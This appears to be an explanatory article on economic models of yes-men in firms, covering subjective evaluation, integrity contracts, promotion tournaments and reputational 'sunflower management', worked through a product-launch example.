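# Economic models of yes-men and of reporting to biased superiors

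## What is a yes-man in economic terms?

In organisational economics, which studies how firms divide up work, authority and pay, a yes-man is a subordinate whose reports are closer to his superior's opinion than his own evidence warrants. He need not be a flatterer or have a weak character. Economists ask what an ordinary, competent person would report, given how his superior judges and pays him. In several of their models, he does best by shifting his report towards her opinion even though she would prefer the truth, and she then decides with less information than her organisation has.

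In the survey *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) trace organisational failures to people who do not want to act in the organisation's interest and people whose limited time and understanding keep them from knowing how. Yes-man behaviour is the first kind of failure. The subordinate has the information and could pass it on, but has no incentive to.

### The launch threshold

Suppose a company has finished a product that may have a dangerous defect. A reviewer examines it and reports to a leader, who decides whether to launch the product or hold it back. A safe launch gains the company G, a harmful one loses it B, and holding the product back brings neither gain nor loss. If p is the probability of harm, the expected value of launching is

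(1 − p)G − pB,

which is positive only when p is below G/(G + B). That ratio is the launch threshold, the probability of serious harm above which a person prefers to hold. With G = 10 and B = 30 it is 10/40, or 0.25.

Garicano and Rayo use the same rule in a model of a boss who must continue or interrupt a project. She earns a large payoff if the project succeeds, nothing if it fails, and a smaller sure sum if she stops it early. She therefore continues when the probability of success exceeds the smaller sum divided by the larger. Adding 30 to every payoff in the launch example puts it in this form, with 40 for success, 0 for failure and 30 for stopping. The probability of safety must then exceed 0.75, so the threshold for harm is again 0.25.

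A leader may bear only part of the loss from a harmful launch. If the launch costs the company 30 but only 10 of that reaches her, through her bonus or her standing, while she enjoys the full gain of 10, her threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. Whenever the probability of harm lies between 0.25 and 0.5, she wants to launch even though the company would do better to wait. At 0.4, she expects to gain 2 from a launch that costs the company an expected 6.

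### What a report is worth

A prior is what someone believes before new evidence arrives. Suppose the reviewer's prior probability of harm is 0.1. The reviewer then runs a test. The result is a signal, or noisy evidence, because the test gives a warning for 80% of harmful products and, mistakenly, for 20% of safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm that each result justifies. Of 1,000 such products, 100 are harmful and produce 80 warnings, while 900 are safe and produce 180. The probability of harm after a warning is therefore 80/260, or about 0.31. After a clean result it is 20/740, or less than 0.03.

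A belief of 0.31 is above the company's threshold, so the reviewer should recommend holding the product. But about 70% of products with a warning are safe, so good advice to hold will usually concern a safe product. This makes it hard for a reviewer to look good by giving that advice.

The review is still worth having. Without it, the company launches on the prior alone and expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. If it launches only after a clean result, it expects 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 6.6. An honest report therefore adds 0.6, minus the cost of the review. Economists measure losses against the first best, the outcome if everyone could see effort and information. *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting* (Boot, Milbourn and Thakor, 2002) models an analyst who assesses investment projects for a vice president. In its first best, the vice president knows the analyst's ability and sees his signal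 herself.

Suppose instead that the reviewer reports "safe" whatever the test shows. A leader who understands his situation ignores him and launches on her prior, and the company is back at 6. He then gains nothing by changing his reports, and she gains nothing by listening, because the reports carry no information. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no one gains by departing alone, and the uninformative kind is called "babbling". Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, points out that such an equilibrium exists in every model where talk is free, because equilibrium does not guarantee that costless messages mean anything. The useful question is whether a more informative equilibrium also exists.

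Much depends on whether a message is cheap talk or hard information. "In my judgement this is too risky" is cheap talk, because it takes no effort to send and the leader cannot check it. A log of a failed test that the leader can rerun is hard information, which the reviewer can withhold but not fake. Garicano and Rayo illustrate the difference with bank loans, where a borrower's audited revenue is hard information and the branch manager's sense of the borrower's character is soft. A reviewer's report normally mixes the two. The test log may be hard, but the reviewer's view that the test was the right one, or that a mild result hints at something worse, is soft.

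### Why the superior's opinion matters to the subordinate

Paying the reviewer by results may not work well, because objective measures are often poor guides to what an employee contributes. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives the example of the food company H.J. Heinz, whose division managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services. Many firms therefore base pay or promotion partly on a superior's judgement, which is called subjective evaluation. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer of welding equipment, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's view of his cooperation, innovation and dependability.

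A reviewer's work leaves less objective evidence of its quality than a welder's. If the leader holds a product back, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Similarly, in Boot and colleagues' model, everyone eventually sees whether an accepted project succeeds, but nobody learns how a rejected one would have turned out. So when the leader acts on a warning, she has to judge it without ever learning whether it was right, and her own opinion of the product is one of the few things she can judge it by.

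Even a reviewer on a fixed salary has reason to care how his superior judges him, because his future pay and jobs depend on being thought able. This motive is called *career concerns*. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* notes that it is stronger the further a worker is from retirement, since a better reputation then has more years to benefit him. In a simple version by Boot and colleagues, the analyst's wage at each date equals the probability that the vice president assigns to his being talented.

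### Three kinds of biased superior

People call a leader "biased towards launching" for at least three reasons, and economists use different models for each.

She may have a strong prior. She has the same stakes as the company and a threshold of 0.25, but she starts from a 0.02 probability of harm, where the reviewer starts from 0.1. Her lower estimate may be correct. One warning raises it only to 0.08, so she launches. Models of pay for agreement and of reputation for ability fit her case. In them, the subordinate worries about what she will think of someone who contradicts her. They require only that she has an opinion and that the reviewer can guess it, even if she is neither mistaken nor stubborn.

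She may have different stakes from the reviewer, like the leader who bears only 10 of the loss, so the two can agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about what to do. Cheap-talk models cover this case, where the obstacle is that each side knows the other wants a different decision.

Or reversing a decision may hurt her personally. Say she has promised the board a launch date and would lose standing worth K by missing it. Holding the launch now gives her −K instead of zero, which raises her threshold to (G + K)/(G + B), or 20/40 = 0.5 when K = 10. The relevant models concern leaders who resist or avoid bad news. Garicano and Rayo cite 1996 work by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in which managers who want a reputation as fast learners become unwilling, over time, to react to new information. They also model a related case, in which a boss faces a penalty if she asks for information,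 gets no good news and goes ahead anyway, so she may prefer not to ask.

The table sets these leaders beside an unbiased one. The second warning comes from an independent test of the same accuracy.

| Leader | Prior | Threshold | Belief and choice after one warning | Belief and choice after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31, hold | 0.64, hold |
| Strong prior | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08, launch | 0.246, launch |
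| Different stakes | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.31, launch | 0.64, hold |
| Cost of reversal | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.31, launch | 0.64, hold |

All three biased leaders launch after one warning, so an onlooker could not tell them apart, but they need different remedies. If the leader's bias comes from different stakes, making her answer for the full loss of 30 brings her threshold back to 0.25. This does not help the other two leaders, who already count the full loss. The leader with a strong prior needs more evidence (a third warning would raise her belief to 0.57), and the leader deterred by the cost of reversal would benefit from a way to postpone without losing face. A real leader can have all three biases at once.

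### Agreement that is not yes-man behaviour

A reviewer who comes to share the leader's view may have learned something from her. Suppose a warning has raised his estimate of the probability of a problem from 0.1 to 0.31, and she tells him that her own engineers ran an equally accurate, independent test and got a clean result. The two signals cancel, so his estimate should fall back to 0.1. It is rational to give weight to what a well-informed leader reports, and doing so does not make him a yes-man.

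Honest deference can still waste information. If he reports only his new conclusion, 0.1, and the leader takes it for an independent assessment, she may count her clean test a second time and arrive at less than 0.03. His warning is then lost, although nobody misreported anything. He can avoid this by also reporting his signal. A related problem arises when people learn from each other's decisions without seeing the evidence behind them. *Learning from the behavior of others* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1998) uses this problem to explain why whole groups converge on the same behaviour and why that behaviour is prone to error. Because groups can converge in this way without yes-men, a unanimous meeting is weak evidence of them.

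Self-deception is also different, because the subordinate believes his own report. A reviewer who wants to think well of the project may talk himself out of the warning and then sincerely report that the product is safe. Removing his incentive to please the leader when he reports would not change what he says. Garicano and Rayo leave groupthink and the rest of organisational psychology out of their survey, and models of yes-men mostly leave them out too. In these models, subordinates know what they saw and choose what to say about it.

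People sometimes keep quiet out of fear. After an accident at BP's Texas City refinery, an inquiry under James Baker reported in 2007 that many workers believed incidents and near misses went unreported, partly for "fear of being blamed or retaliated against", as Garicano and Rayo recount. Economists can model this simply as a penalty on the messenger, which readily explains the silence. The models of pay and reputation are more surprising because nobody in them punishes the messenger. Even if the leader wants the truth and says so, and the reviewer believes her, he can still gain by agreeing with her.

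One way to sort these cases is to imagine that the reviewer can send the leader his assessment anonymously, with no possible effect on his pay, prospects or treatment. The persuaded reviewer and the self-deceived one would write the same assessment as before. The frightened reviewer and the one who agreed for the sake of his bonus or reputation would write a different one. This test would not identify a reviewer who misreports because he wants a different decision from the leader's. He would go on misreporting, since anonymity does not align their aims.

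### How the models developed

The formal literature starts in the early 1980s, although Garicano and Rayo note that some of its ideas were already in Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 work on the behaviour of firms. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed hard information and found that, under fairly general conditions, people end up disclosing it: those with the best news reveal it, those with the next best follow so as not to be taken for worse, and so on until only those with the worst news have no reason to speak. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk and showed that a better-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's gives only coarse information, though it can be more precise when their interests are closer.

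Neither line of work included a subordinate who cared about looking able. Research on career concerns, which Bengt Holmström began in 1982 and continued with Joan Ricart i Costa in 1986, introduced this motive. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) then showed how managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may ignore their private information and copy others' investment decisions.

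The term "yes men" entered the theory with *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), in which Prendergast derived conformity from subjective evaluation. When a firm must judge effort by a supervisor's opinion, workers have a reason to match that opinion. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), Ewerhart and Schmitz replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports.

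The reputation models that followed changed what the subordinate wants people to think of him. In Morris's 2001 model, the adviser shares the decision maker's aims but may lie solely to avoid looking biased. A year later, Boot and colleagues returned to the fear of looking incompetent. They named the result "sunflower management" because managers turn towards their bosses as sunflowers turn towards the sun. It occurs in their model even though the vice president eventually sees how every project she accepted turned out.

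## Why does paying for good judgement produce agreement?

A leader who hires a reviewer wants careful work, but she cannot see how hard he tries. A flat salary gives him no reason to flatter her, but also little reason to work. To pay him for good reports, she needs a way to tell which ones are good. If she judges them by her own opinion, she gets the conformity that Prendergast described, which arises from the firm's need to motivate effort.

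### A bonus for coming close

In Prendergast's model, the worker gathers a signal about some quantity that matters to the firm, and the more effort he makes, the more accurate his signal is. The manager has a noisy signal of her own. There is no objective measure to base pay on, so the worker earns a reward when his report is close enough to her estimate. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) explains this arrangement and develops a related model.

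Suppose the reviewer and the leader are estimating how dangerous a product is, on a scale where zero is the average for products of its kind and higher numbers mean more danger. The true danger has a variance of 1 across products (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The reviewer's test gives him a signal s, and the leader's own inspection gives her a signal m. Each signal equals the truth plus an error with variance 1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped). The reviewer's bonus shrinks as the squared gap between his report and m grows, so he reports his best guess of m. He would report the same number if he had to land within a fixed distance of her estimate, as in Prendergast's version.

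At first this works well. Half of the variation in s is error, so the reviewer's best estimate of the truth is 0.5s. He knows nothing about the leader's error, so 0.5s is also his best guess of m. If his test result is 2, he reports 1. The leader knows how he arrives at his reports, so she doubles the figure to recover his test result and combines it with her own.

The bonus also gives him a reason to run the test. Without the test he would report zero, and the expected squared gap would be 2, the variance of m. With the test the gap falls to 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from his remaining uncertainty about the truth and 1 from the leader's error. He can reduce only the first part, so he works just as hard for a leader who judges badly as for one who judges well, provided her errors are unbiased. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for a hierarchy in which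 each superior penalises the workers below her for inaccurate answers. A worker's best response to an unbiased superior does not depend on how precise that superior is.

The reviewer's report changes if he knows the leader is biased. If her estimates run 1 too low on average, he does best to report 0.5s − 1. If she is unaware of her bias, she will double his report as usual and conclude that his test result was 2 lower than it was.

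### What happens when he hears her opinion

Now let the reviewer pick up a hint of what the leader thinks about this particular product, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. Call the hint z, and let it equal m plus a further error with variance 1. He now has two clues to m and must decide how heavily to weigh each. The best weights, a on his test and b on the hint, leave an error that is uncorrelated with either clue. Here s has a variance of 2, z has a variance of 3, and their covariance (a measure of how far they move together) is 1. The covariance of m with s is 1 and with z is 2. The weights must therefore satisfy

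2a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 2,

which gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. He reports 0.2s + 0.6z.

The reviewer has good reason to put some weight on the hint, z, because the leader has inspected the product and her opinion is evidence. If he wanted only to estimate the danger, he would report 0.4s + 0.2z. The bonus leads him to halve the weight on his own test, s, and triple the weight on z, because z also contains information about the leader's error, and he earns more by matching that error than by correcting it.

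If his test gives 2 and the hint is −1, his honest estimate of the danger is 0.6, but he reports −0.2. He believes the product is more dangerous than average but reports that it is slightly safer than average.

### Why the leader cannot correct for it

Even if the leader knows the weights exactly and expects the shading, she cannot recover his test result from his report. To do so, she would have to subtract 0.6z and multiply the rest by five, but she does not know z, the hint he heard. She knows only m, and not how accurately the hint conveyed it.

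A report of −0.2 could come from a test result of 2 and a hint of −1, or from a reassuring test result of −1 and a hint of zero. If she subtracts 0.6m and multiplies by five, she gets s plus three times the error in the hint. The hint's error has a variance of 1, so three times that error has a variance of 9, and the test's own error brings the total to 10. His careful test is therefore worth no more to her than an honest report of a test with ten times the error variance.

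With only her own evidence, the leader's uncertainty about the danger has a variance of 0.5. An honest report of s would reduce it to 0.33, but the shaded report reduces it only to 0.48, so shading removes six-sevenths of the benefit of consulting him.

The damage depends on how accurately he can read her. In the table, the gain from testing is how much running the test reduces the expected squared gap between his report and m. This gain therefore measures how much the bonus rewards his effort.

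| Error variance of the hint | Weight on his test | Weight on the hint | Leader's remaining variance | Reviewer's gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.50 | none | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Zero (he knows m) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, z equals m, so the reviewer can earn the whole bonus by repeating the leader's opinion. He therefore puts no weight on his test, and his report contains nothing she didn't already know. He also has no reason to run the test.

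The last column shows that his effort starts to fall well before that point. When the hint has an error variance of 1, the bonus rewards testing so much less that the firm would have to pay 7.5 times as much per unit of accuracy to give him the same reason to test as he had with no hint.

He may also earn more by investigating the leader than by testing the product. If he starts with neither clue, testing reduces the expected gap from 2 to 1.5, while finding out z reduces it to 0.67. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point about Prendergast's model in *Why Yes Men*, noting that such a bonus may richly reward efforts to learn the boss's view, even though a boss who wants a good estimate gets nothing from them. Similarly, if the firm employs several reviewers and pays each for coming close to the others, each gains from learning what his colleagues will write. They could even agree on a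 number without testing anything.

### Weak bonuses and central decisions

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Suppose that on a flat salary the reviewer puts in less work, and the error variance of his test rises from 1 to 4. He has nothing to gain from shading his report, so he reports what he found. The leader's remaining variance is then 0.44, which is lower than the 0.48 she gets from a careful test and a shaded report. In this example she should prefer the flat salary unless it raises the test's error variance above 10, which would mean that the reviewer does almost nothing without a bonus.

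A firm can compromise between a flat salary and a strong bonus, at least if the reviewer cares somewhat about accuracy. If he cares only about money, even a tiny bonus produces the full shading. But suppose he also dislikes departing from his honest estimate, and his dislike grows with the square of the departure. When this dislike matters as much to him as the bonus, he reports 0.3s + 0.4z, which is as useful to the leader as a test with an error variance of 2.8. If the firm makes the bonus four times as large, that error variance rises to 5.7. A larger bonus makes the reviewer work harder but report less honestly, so the firm has to choose how much honesty to give up for more effort.

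Economists usually explain weak incentives by risk, since bonuses make pay uncertain and firms must compensate workers who dislike uncertainty. Prendergast's explanation does not depend on workers disliking risk, because the inefficiency in his model remains when they are risk-neutral and care only about average pay. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, find that firms also make pay less sensitive to performance when supervisors have favourites, again with risk-neutral workers. A firm could monitor supervisors' decisions directly to catch favouritism, but supervisors would then have a reason to match their reviewers' opinions and become yes-men themselves. Prendergast and Topel therefore expect firms to rely on indirect measures, such as wages attached to jobs and bureaucratic rules for allocating rewards.

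Prendergast also predicts more centralised decisions, and the example suggests why. Suppose the leader is too busy to combine two sets of evidence, so she must either set the danger estimate alone or let the reviewer set it. If she uses only m, her expected squared error is 0.5. If the reviewer uses s and z honestly, his is 0.4, so she should delegate. But if she will later judge his figure against her own opinion to set his bonus, he reports 0.2s + 0.6z and the error doubles to 0.8. She then does better to decide alone because her own bonus scheme makes his estimate less reliable, though an outsider might put her choice down to a love of control.

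### Hiding the opinion

The top row of the table suggests an easy remedy, which is for the leader to keep her opinion to herself until the report is in. In the model, this removes the problem completely, because a reviewer with no hint of her opinion can't shade the report towards it. Hanson objects to the model because the bosses of real yes-men usually announce their views.

Secrecy also has a drawback, which de Bettignies and Zabojnik analyse in a model with no yes-men. They change the worker's reward so that he benefits only if the project goes ahead, which happens only if the manager's final estimate proves close enough to the truth. In their illustration, a drug company has to guess the design of a safe and effective drug, and clinical trials later reveal whether its guess was close enough. Since the worker gains from an accurate estimate, he has no reason to agree with the manager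 for the sake of agreeing.

Even so, the leader may want to conceal what she knows, because it makes the worker's information less valuable. In the launch example, a test reduces the variance of the danger estimate from 1 to 0.5 if nobody has other evidence, but only from 0.5 to 0.33 if the leader already has m. A reviewer who learns that she has m therefore expects a third of the benefit from the same test. But he can also use her information to direct his search and avoid rediscovering what she knows, which de Bettignies and Zabojnik represent as a lower cost of effort. She shares when this saving is large and may conceal when it is small. The more accurate her signal, the less she shares, because the worker is tempted to rely on accurate information and do less himself.

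Concealment also hurts the manager when she really knows nothing. A worker who expects managers to hide information will suspect that she is doing so, and he will hold back some effort. De Bettignies and Zabojnik show that she would share information more often if she could commit in advance to a rule that she would later want to break. They suggest that some firms make this commitment through "open book" management, in which employees routinely see detailed operating and financial records.

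A leader who judges reports by her own opinion, m, faces a harder choice about whether to share it than the leader in their model. If she shares m, the reviewer has less reason to work and can also tailor the report to match it.

### Integrity contracts

Ewerhart and Schmitz argue that the firm can get both effort and honesty, and achieve the first best, with what they call integrity contracts.

A simple contract shows how this is possible in the launch example. Until now the leader has used one number both to estimate the danger and to set the reviewer's pay. Suppose she instead asks the reviewer for two numbers, his test result and a forecast of what her own inspection found. His bonus depends only on how close the forecast comes to m.

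With a test result of 2 and a hint of −1, he writes "2" in the first box and "−0.2" in the second. The forecast in the second box matches the one he reported under the old scheme and earns him the same bonus. But the leader no longer has to extract his evidence from the forecast, because it is in the first box. She combines 2 with her own signal, and her remaining variance falls to 0.33, the same as if he had never heard the hint.

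The reviewer still has a reason to run the test, because s helps him to forecast m, but the reason is weaker than it was without the hint. The firm must therefore make the bonus more sensitive to accuracy. The test reduces the leader's remaining variance, which matters to the firm, by 0.167, but it reduces the expected squared gap, which determines the reviewer's bonus, by only 0.067. If the bonus pays 2.5 times as much for each unit reduction in the squared gap as the firm gains from each unit reduction in variance, he will run the test exactly when it is worth its cost. The firm can then lower his fixed salary so that his average pay just covers the cost of his work.

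Under the two-box contract, the bonus does not stop him from writing a false number in the first box, but it gives him no reason to. A small stake in the quality of the decision, such as a few shares in the company, is therefore enough to make the truth strictly better for him. Under the old scheme, the stake would have had to outweigh the bonus, so a small one would have achieved little.

The contract depends on several things that a firm may find hard to supply:

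- The leader's estimate has to be on record before she reads the reviewer's forecast. Otherwise she can save money by claiming afterwards that she thought something else. The firm can have her lodge m with a third party, or pay the bonus out of a fixed fund that goes to other staff if he does not earn it.
- The reviewer's knowledge of her opinion has to be imperfect. If he knows m exactly, his forecast is perfect without a test and the bonus buys no effort. The contract protects his honesty even then, but he has no test result to be honest about.
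- Hints have to reach him more or less by accident. If he can seek them out, the bonus rewards him for spending his time on the leader instead of the product. His report stays truthful, but the firm pays for effort it does not want.
- He has to be willing to accept variable pay. If he dislikes risk, or if the law or his savings prevent the firm from paying him very little after a bad forecast, the scheme costs more than the work is worth to him and the first best is out of reach.
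- His answer in the first box must not affect his treatment in any other way. If the leader remembers at promotion time that he wrote "2" when she thought "−1", he again has a reason to write something closer to −1.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a contract can specify a bonus formula but can hardly specify what the leader will think of the reviewer. Even with these limits, Ewerhart and Schmitz's reply to Prendergast shows that judging people by a superior's opinion does not by itself force them to misreport. In the example, the problem arises because the leader uses the same number both to set pay and as evidence, and a form with two boxes removes most of it. Unlike a bonus for early warning, which would favour bad news, such a contract leaves the reviewer equally free to report good news or bad.

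Walter Block raises another objection in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001). He argues that private firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the lasting problem is in government, where no market corrects it. This is a weak reply to Prendergast's model, because its firms already choose the best contract they can, and a rival that cannot observe effort either will bear the same loss. Competition removes firms that handle the problem worse than others do, but it doesn't remove the problem itself. Block's argument is stronger when combined with integrity contracts. If these cost little to run, the firms that adopted them should have gained an advantage and others should have copied them.

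### Promotion contests

Many employees get their largest rises by winning promotion over a colleague, so a bonus formula matters less to them. Economists call such a contest a rank-order tournament, because the prize depends only on who did better. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published a standard analysis in 1981. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2007) study a tournament in which employees gather private information and use it to make an investment decision. They find that competition for promotion can turn the employees into yes-men, whose decisions agree too much with their supervisor's initial view. This happens when she holds that view strongly and the parties receive little information afterwards.

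Both conditions matter in the case of the leader with a strong prior, who puts the probability of harm at 0.02 before any test. Two reviewers are competing for one promotion, and each decides whether to launch his own product. One of them gets a warning from his test. Even if the leader accepts the warning as genuine, her estimate stays well below her launch threshold. If he holds his product back and nothing else comes to light before she fills the post, she will think he gave up a good launch, and his rival will look like the better judge. He expects this, so he launches. He might act differently if two more independent tests were on the way, because three warnings would bring her estimate to 0.57 and she would agree that he was right to hold. If her prior were 0.1, a single warning would raise her estimate to 0.31, and he could hold the product without hurting his chance of promotion.

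The reviewers in this contest conform to a view that the leader held before any evidence arrived and that everyone around her may know. Keeping quiet until the report is in solved the problem in Prendergast's model, but it is little help here because the reviewers don't need to discover the leader's private opinion.

Nyman and Cummins list four responses that a firm may adopt. One is to raise the reward for winning, for example through a larger pay rise on promotion, whereas Prendergast advises weaker incentives. A likely reason for raising it is that employees with more at stake gather better evidence. One warning from the usual test cannot overcome the leader's strong prior, but one from a test that warns for 99% of harmful products and 1% of safe ones would raise her probability of harm to 0.67. If she can see how good the test is, a reviewer who has done the extra work can therefore act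 on the warning and expect her to approve. In Prendergast's model, however, the worker has a private hint about the manager's signal, and a larger bonus makes him value the hint as well as the test. Whether a firm should strengthen or weaken its rewards thus depends on whether its staff would respond by studying the product or by working out what the boss thinks.

The firm may also make the employees' information more closely related by holding contests among people with similar tasks. If both reviewers examine products built on the same component, a warning for one makes a warning for the other more likely. Two independent warnings about the shared component would bring the leader almost to her threshold. A reviewer who gets a warning can then hope that his rival's evidence will support him.

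A third possibility is to have a committee evaluate the employees, so that any one supervisor's prior matters less. Suppose its three members start from probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, and each has a threshold of 0.25. After one warning, their probabilities rise to 0.08, 0.31 and 0.63. Two of the three now think that holding was right, so the reviewer who held his product wins the vote. This protection depends on the members starting from different views, since three people with the first member's prior would all have voted against him.

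Finally, the firm can replace the contest with individual contracts. An employee then no longer loses by holding a product back while his rival launches one. But someone must still judge whether he chose well. If the same supervisor does this and the firm pays him for matching her opinion, he again faces the bonus that Prendergast described.

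## When does disagreement look like incompetence?

An integrity contract fails if the leader later thinks less of a reviewer for an honest answer, and sometimes she has good reason to. Able reviewers are right more often than poor ones. If she is already fairly sure that a product is safe, a reviewer who calls it dangerous is probably wrong, which suggests that he is not very good. Boot and colleagues base their model of sunflower management on this inference. Their reviewers need no bonus to make them work, so pay for matching the leader's opinion does not explain why they agree with her.

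### Judging the product and the reviewer together

Applied to the launch example, this model has a reviewer who is either talented or less talented and knows which he is. A talented reviewer always finds out whether the product is safe. A less talented one gets the wrong result with probability ε, below one half. The leader doesn't know the reviewer's type, only the share of reviewers who are talented, β. She starts with a probability θ that the product is safe, and the reviewer knows θ. He tests the product and recommends launching or holding it. The calculations here use β = 0.45 and ε = 0.25, the values in Boot and colleagues' own illustrations.

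Suppose that every reviewer reports honestly and that the leader is 90% sure the product is safe, so the probability of harm is 0.1, as in the original example. Out of 1,000 such products, talented reviewers examine 450. They recommend launching the 405 safe ones and holding the 45 harmful ones. Less talented reviewers examine the other 550, of which 495 are safe and 55 are harmful. They recommend holding a quarter of the safe ones (about 124) and three-quarters of the harmful ones (about 41), for a total of about 165.

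Only 45 of the 210 recommendations to hold therefore come from talented reviewers. When the leader hears "hold", the probability that her reviewer is talented falls from 0.45 to 0.21. When she hears "launch", it rises to 405/790, or 0.51. In general, the probability that a reviewer who says "hold" is talented is

β(1 − θ) / [β(1 − θ) + (1 − β)(εθ + (1 − ε)(1 − θ))].

The leader is reasoning correctly here and need not be vain or hostile to criticism. If she started with no opinion (θ = 0.5), talented and less talented reviewers would each recommend holding half of the products, so her estimate of the reviewer would stay at 0.45 whatever he said.

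### Why only the less talented shade their advice

The leader sets the reviewer's wage equal to his reputation for talent, once after his recommendation and again after she sees how a launched product performed. In the illustrations, the later wage counts half as much to him as the earlier one. A successful launch raises his reputation a little, but a harmful one destroys it, because a talented reviewer would never have recommended launching a harmful product.

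Suppose a less talented reviewer gets a warning about a product that the leader thinks is 90% safe. He knows that his test is often wrong, so he still puts the probability of safety at 0.75. If the leader expected honest reports from everyone, "launch" would earn him 0.51 now and, on average, 0.39 later, worth 0.71 in total. "Hold" would earn him 0.21 at both dates, worth 0.32 in total, so he would rather recommend launching.

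But less talented reviewers can't always ignore their warnings. If they did, only talented reviewers would ever say "hold", and saying it would prove a reviewer's talent, so less talented reviewers would want to say it too. In equilibrium they randomize, and in this example they say "launch" after about 62% of warnings, the rate that makes both recommendations equally attractive to them. The leader expects this, so "hold" leaves a reviewer with a reputation of 0.42 and "launch" with 0.45. After allowing for the risk of a harmful launch, each recommendation is worth 0.63 to a less talented reviewer who has received a warning.

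A talented reviewer who has found a defect, by contrast, knows that the launch would go wrong and ruin his reputation, so "launch" is worth only 0.45 to him and "hold" is worth 0.63. Boot and colleagues prove that talented reviewers always report what they find, and that the other reviewers' reports become more distorted as the leader's opinion becomes stronger in either direction. The table gives the result for several opinions.

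| Leader's probability that the product is safe | Reputation after "hold" if all are honest | Reputation after "launch" if all are honest | What less talented reviewers do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.21 | Say "hold" after 78% of clean results |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.38 | Say "hold" after 34% of clean results |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Say "hold" after 4% of clean results |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.47 | Report honestly |
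| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.49 | Say "launch" after 6% of warnings |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Say "launch" after 62% of warnings |

More distorted advice can cost a company less. With the payoffs of the launch example, an honest review of a product that is 80% likely to be safe adds about 4.1 to the company's expected profit. In equilibrium, less talented reviewers suppress 31% of their warnings about such a product, which reduces the gain to about 3.7. When the product is 90% likely to be safe, they suppress twice as many, but the company loses nothing. A less talented reviewer's warning then puts the probability of harm at exactly 0.25, which is the launch threshold, so the company does equally well whether or not it acts on the warning. If the 90% estimate is wrong and only 80% of such products are safe, the suppressed warnings cost the company about a fifth of what an honest review would have added.

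A leader who understands all this will ask for fewer reviews. Boot and colleagues assume that each review has a cost, and they find that she decides alone when her opinion is strong and delegates when she is unsure. They also find a tendency to overinvest. If she can't launch a product without a review, and can have only one of two competing products reviewed, she picks the one she already thinks is better. Reviewers then mostly see products she favours, which are the ones they endorse too readily. Boot and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why firms tend to perform poorly after raising new capital, but they don't test the idea.

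### Why flat pay does not last

In the previous section, a flat salary removed the reviewer's reason to flatter the leader but also reduced his effort. In the sunflower model, advising takes no effort, so a flat salary at both dates would seem to solve the problem completely. The reviewer would gain nothing by shading his advice and would report honestly.

Neither side would keep to the arrangement. Other employers see what the leader sees, so a reviewer whose reputation would earn him more elsewhere will leave unless she raises his salary. If his reputation is worth less than his salary, she will want to dismiss him unless he accepts a cut. They renegotiate, and his pay ends up following his reputation. He foresees this when he writes his report, so the promise of flat pay does not make him honest.

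She might instead offer reviewers a choice of contracts that leads the talented and the less talented to identify themselves. Boot and colleagues reply that this also requires commitment, because once a reviewer's choice has revealed his talent, both sides may prefer to replace the contract with a better one.

The argument is strongest where outsiders learn about a reviewer's reputation. If they never learn what he recommended, the firm can keep a good reviewer without matching his pay to his reputation. It would still have to avoid dismissing reviewers who look weak, and a tenure rule or a long notice period might help it do so.

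### Products that never launch

In the table, less talented reviewers suppress clean results more often than warnings. When the leader thinks a product is 70% likely to be safe, they suppress 6% of their warnings, but when she thinks it is 30% likely to be safe, they suppress 34% of their clean results. At 50%, where she has no opinion to agree with, they still lean slightly towards holding. They do so because the leader eventually learns whether a reviewer was right only if the product is launched, so a wrong recommendation to hold goes undetected.

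With these numbers, less talented reviewers are honest only when the leader thinks the probability that the product is safe is between about 0.54 and 0.67. If people also learned whether held products would have done harm, the range would be 0.37 to 0.63, almost twice as wide and centred on 0.5. Most of the improvement would come from reviewers who currently recommend holding products with clean results. A leader who tends to favour launching would gain less, and some of her reviewers would suppress slightly more warnings, because a mistaken warning could then expose them too.

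Boot and colleagues find that patience has a similar double effect. Reviewers who care more about their later reputation are less willing to endorse a product just because the leader likes it, since a harmful launch would hurt them more, but they are also quicker to reject products that she doubts. In a related model, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) finds that if failure does more damage to experts of high standing, a better reputation makes risky recommendations rarer but more accurate.

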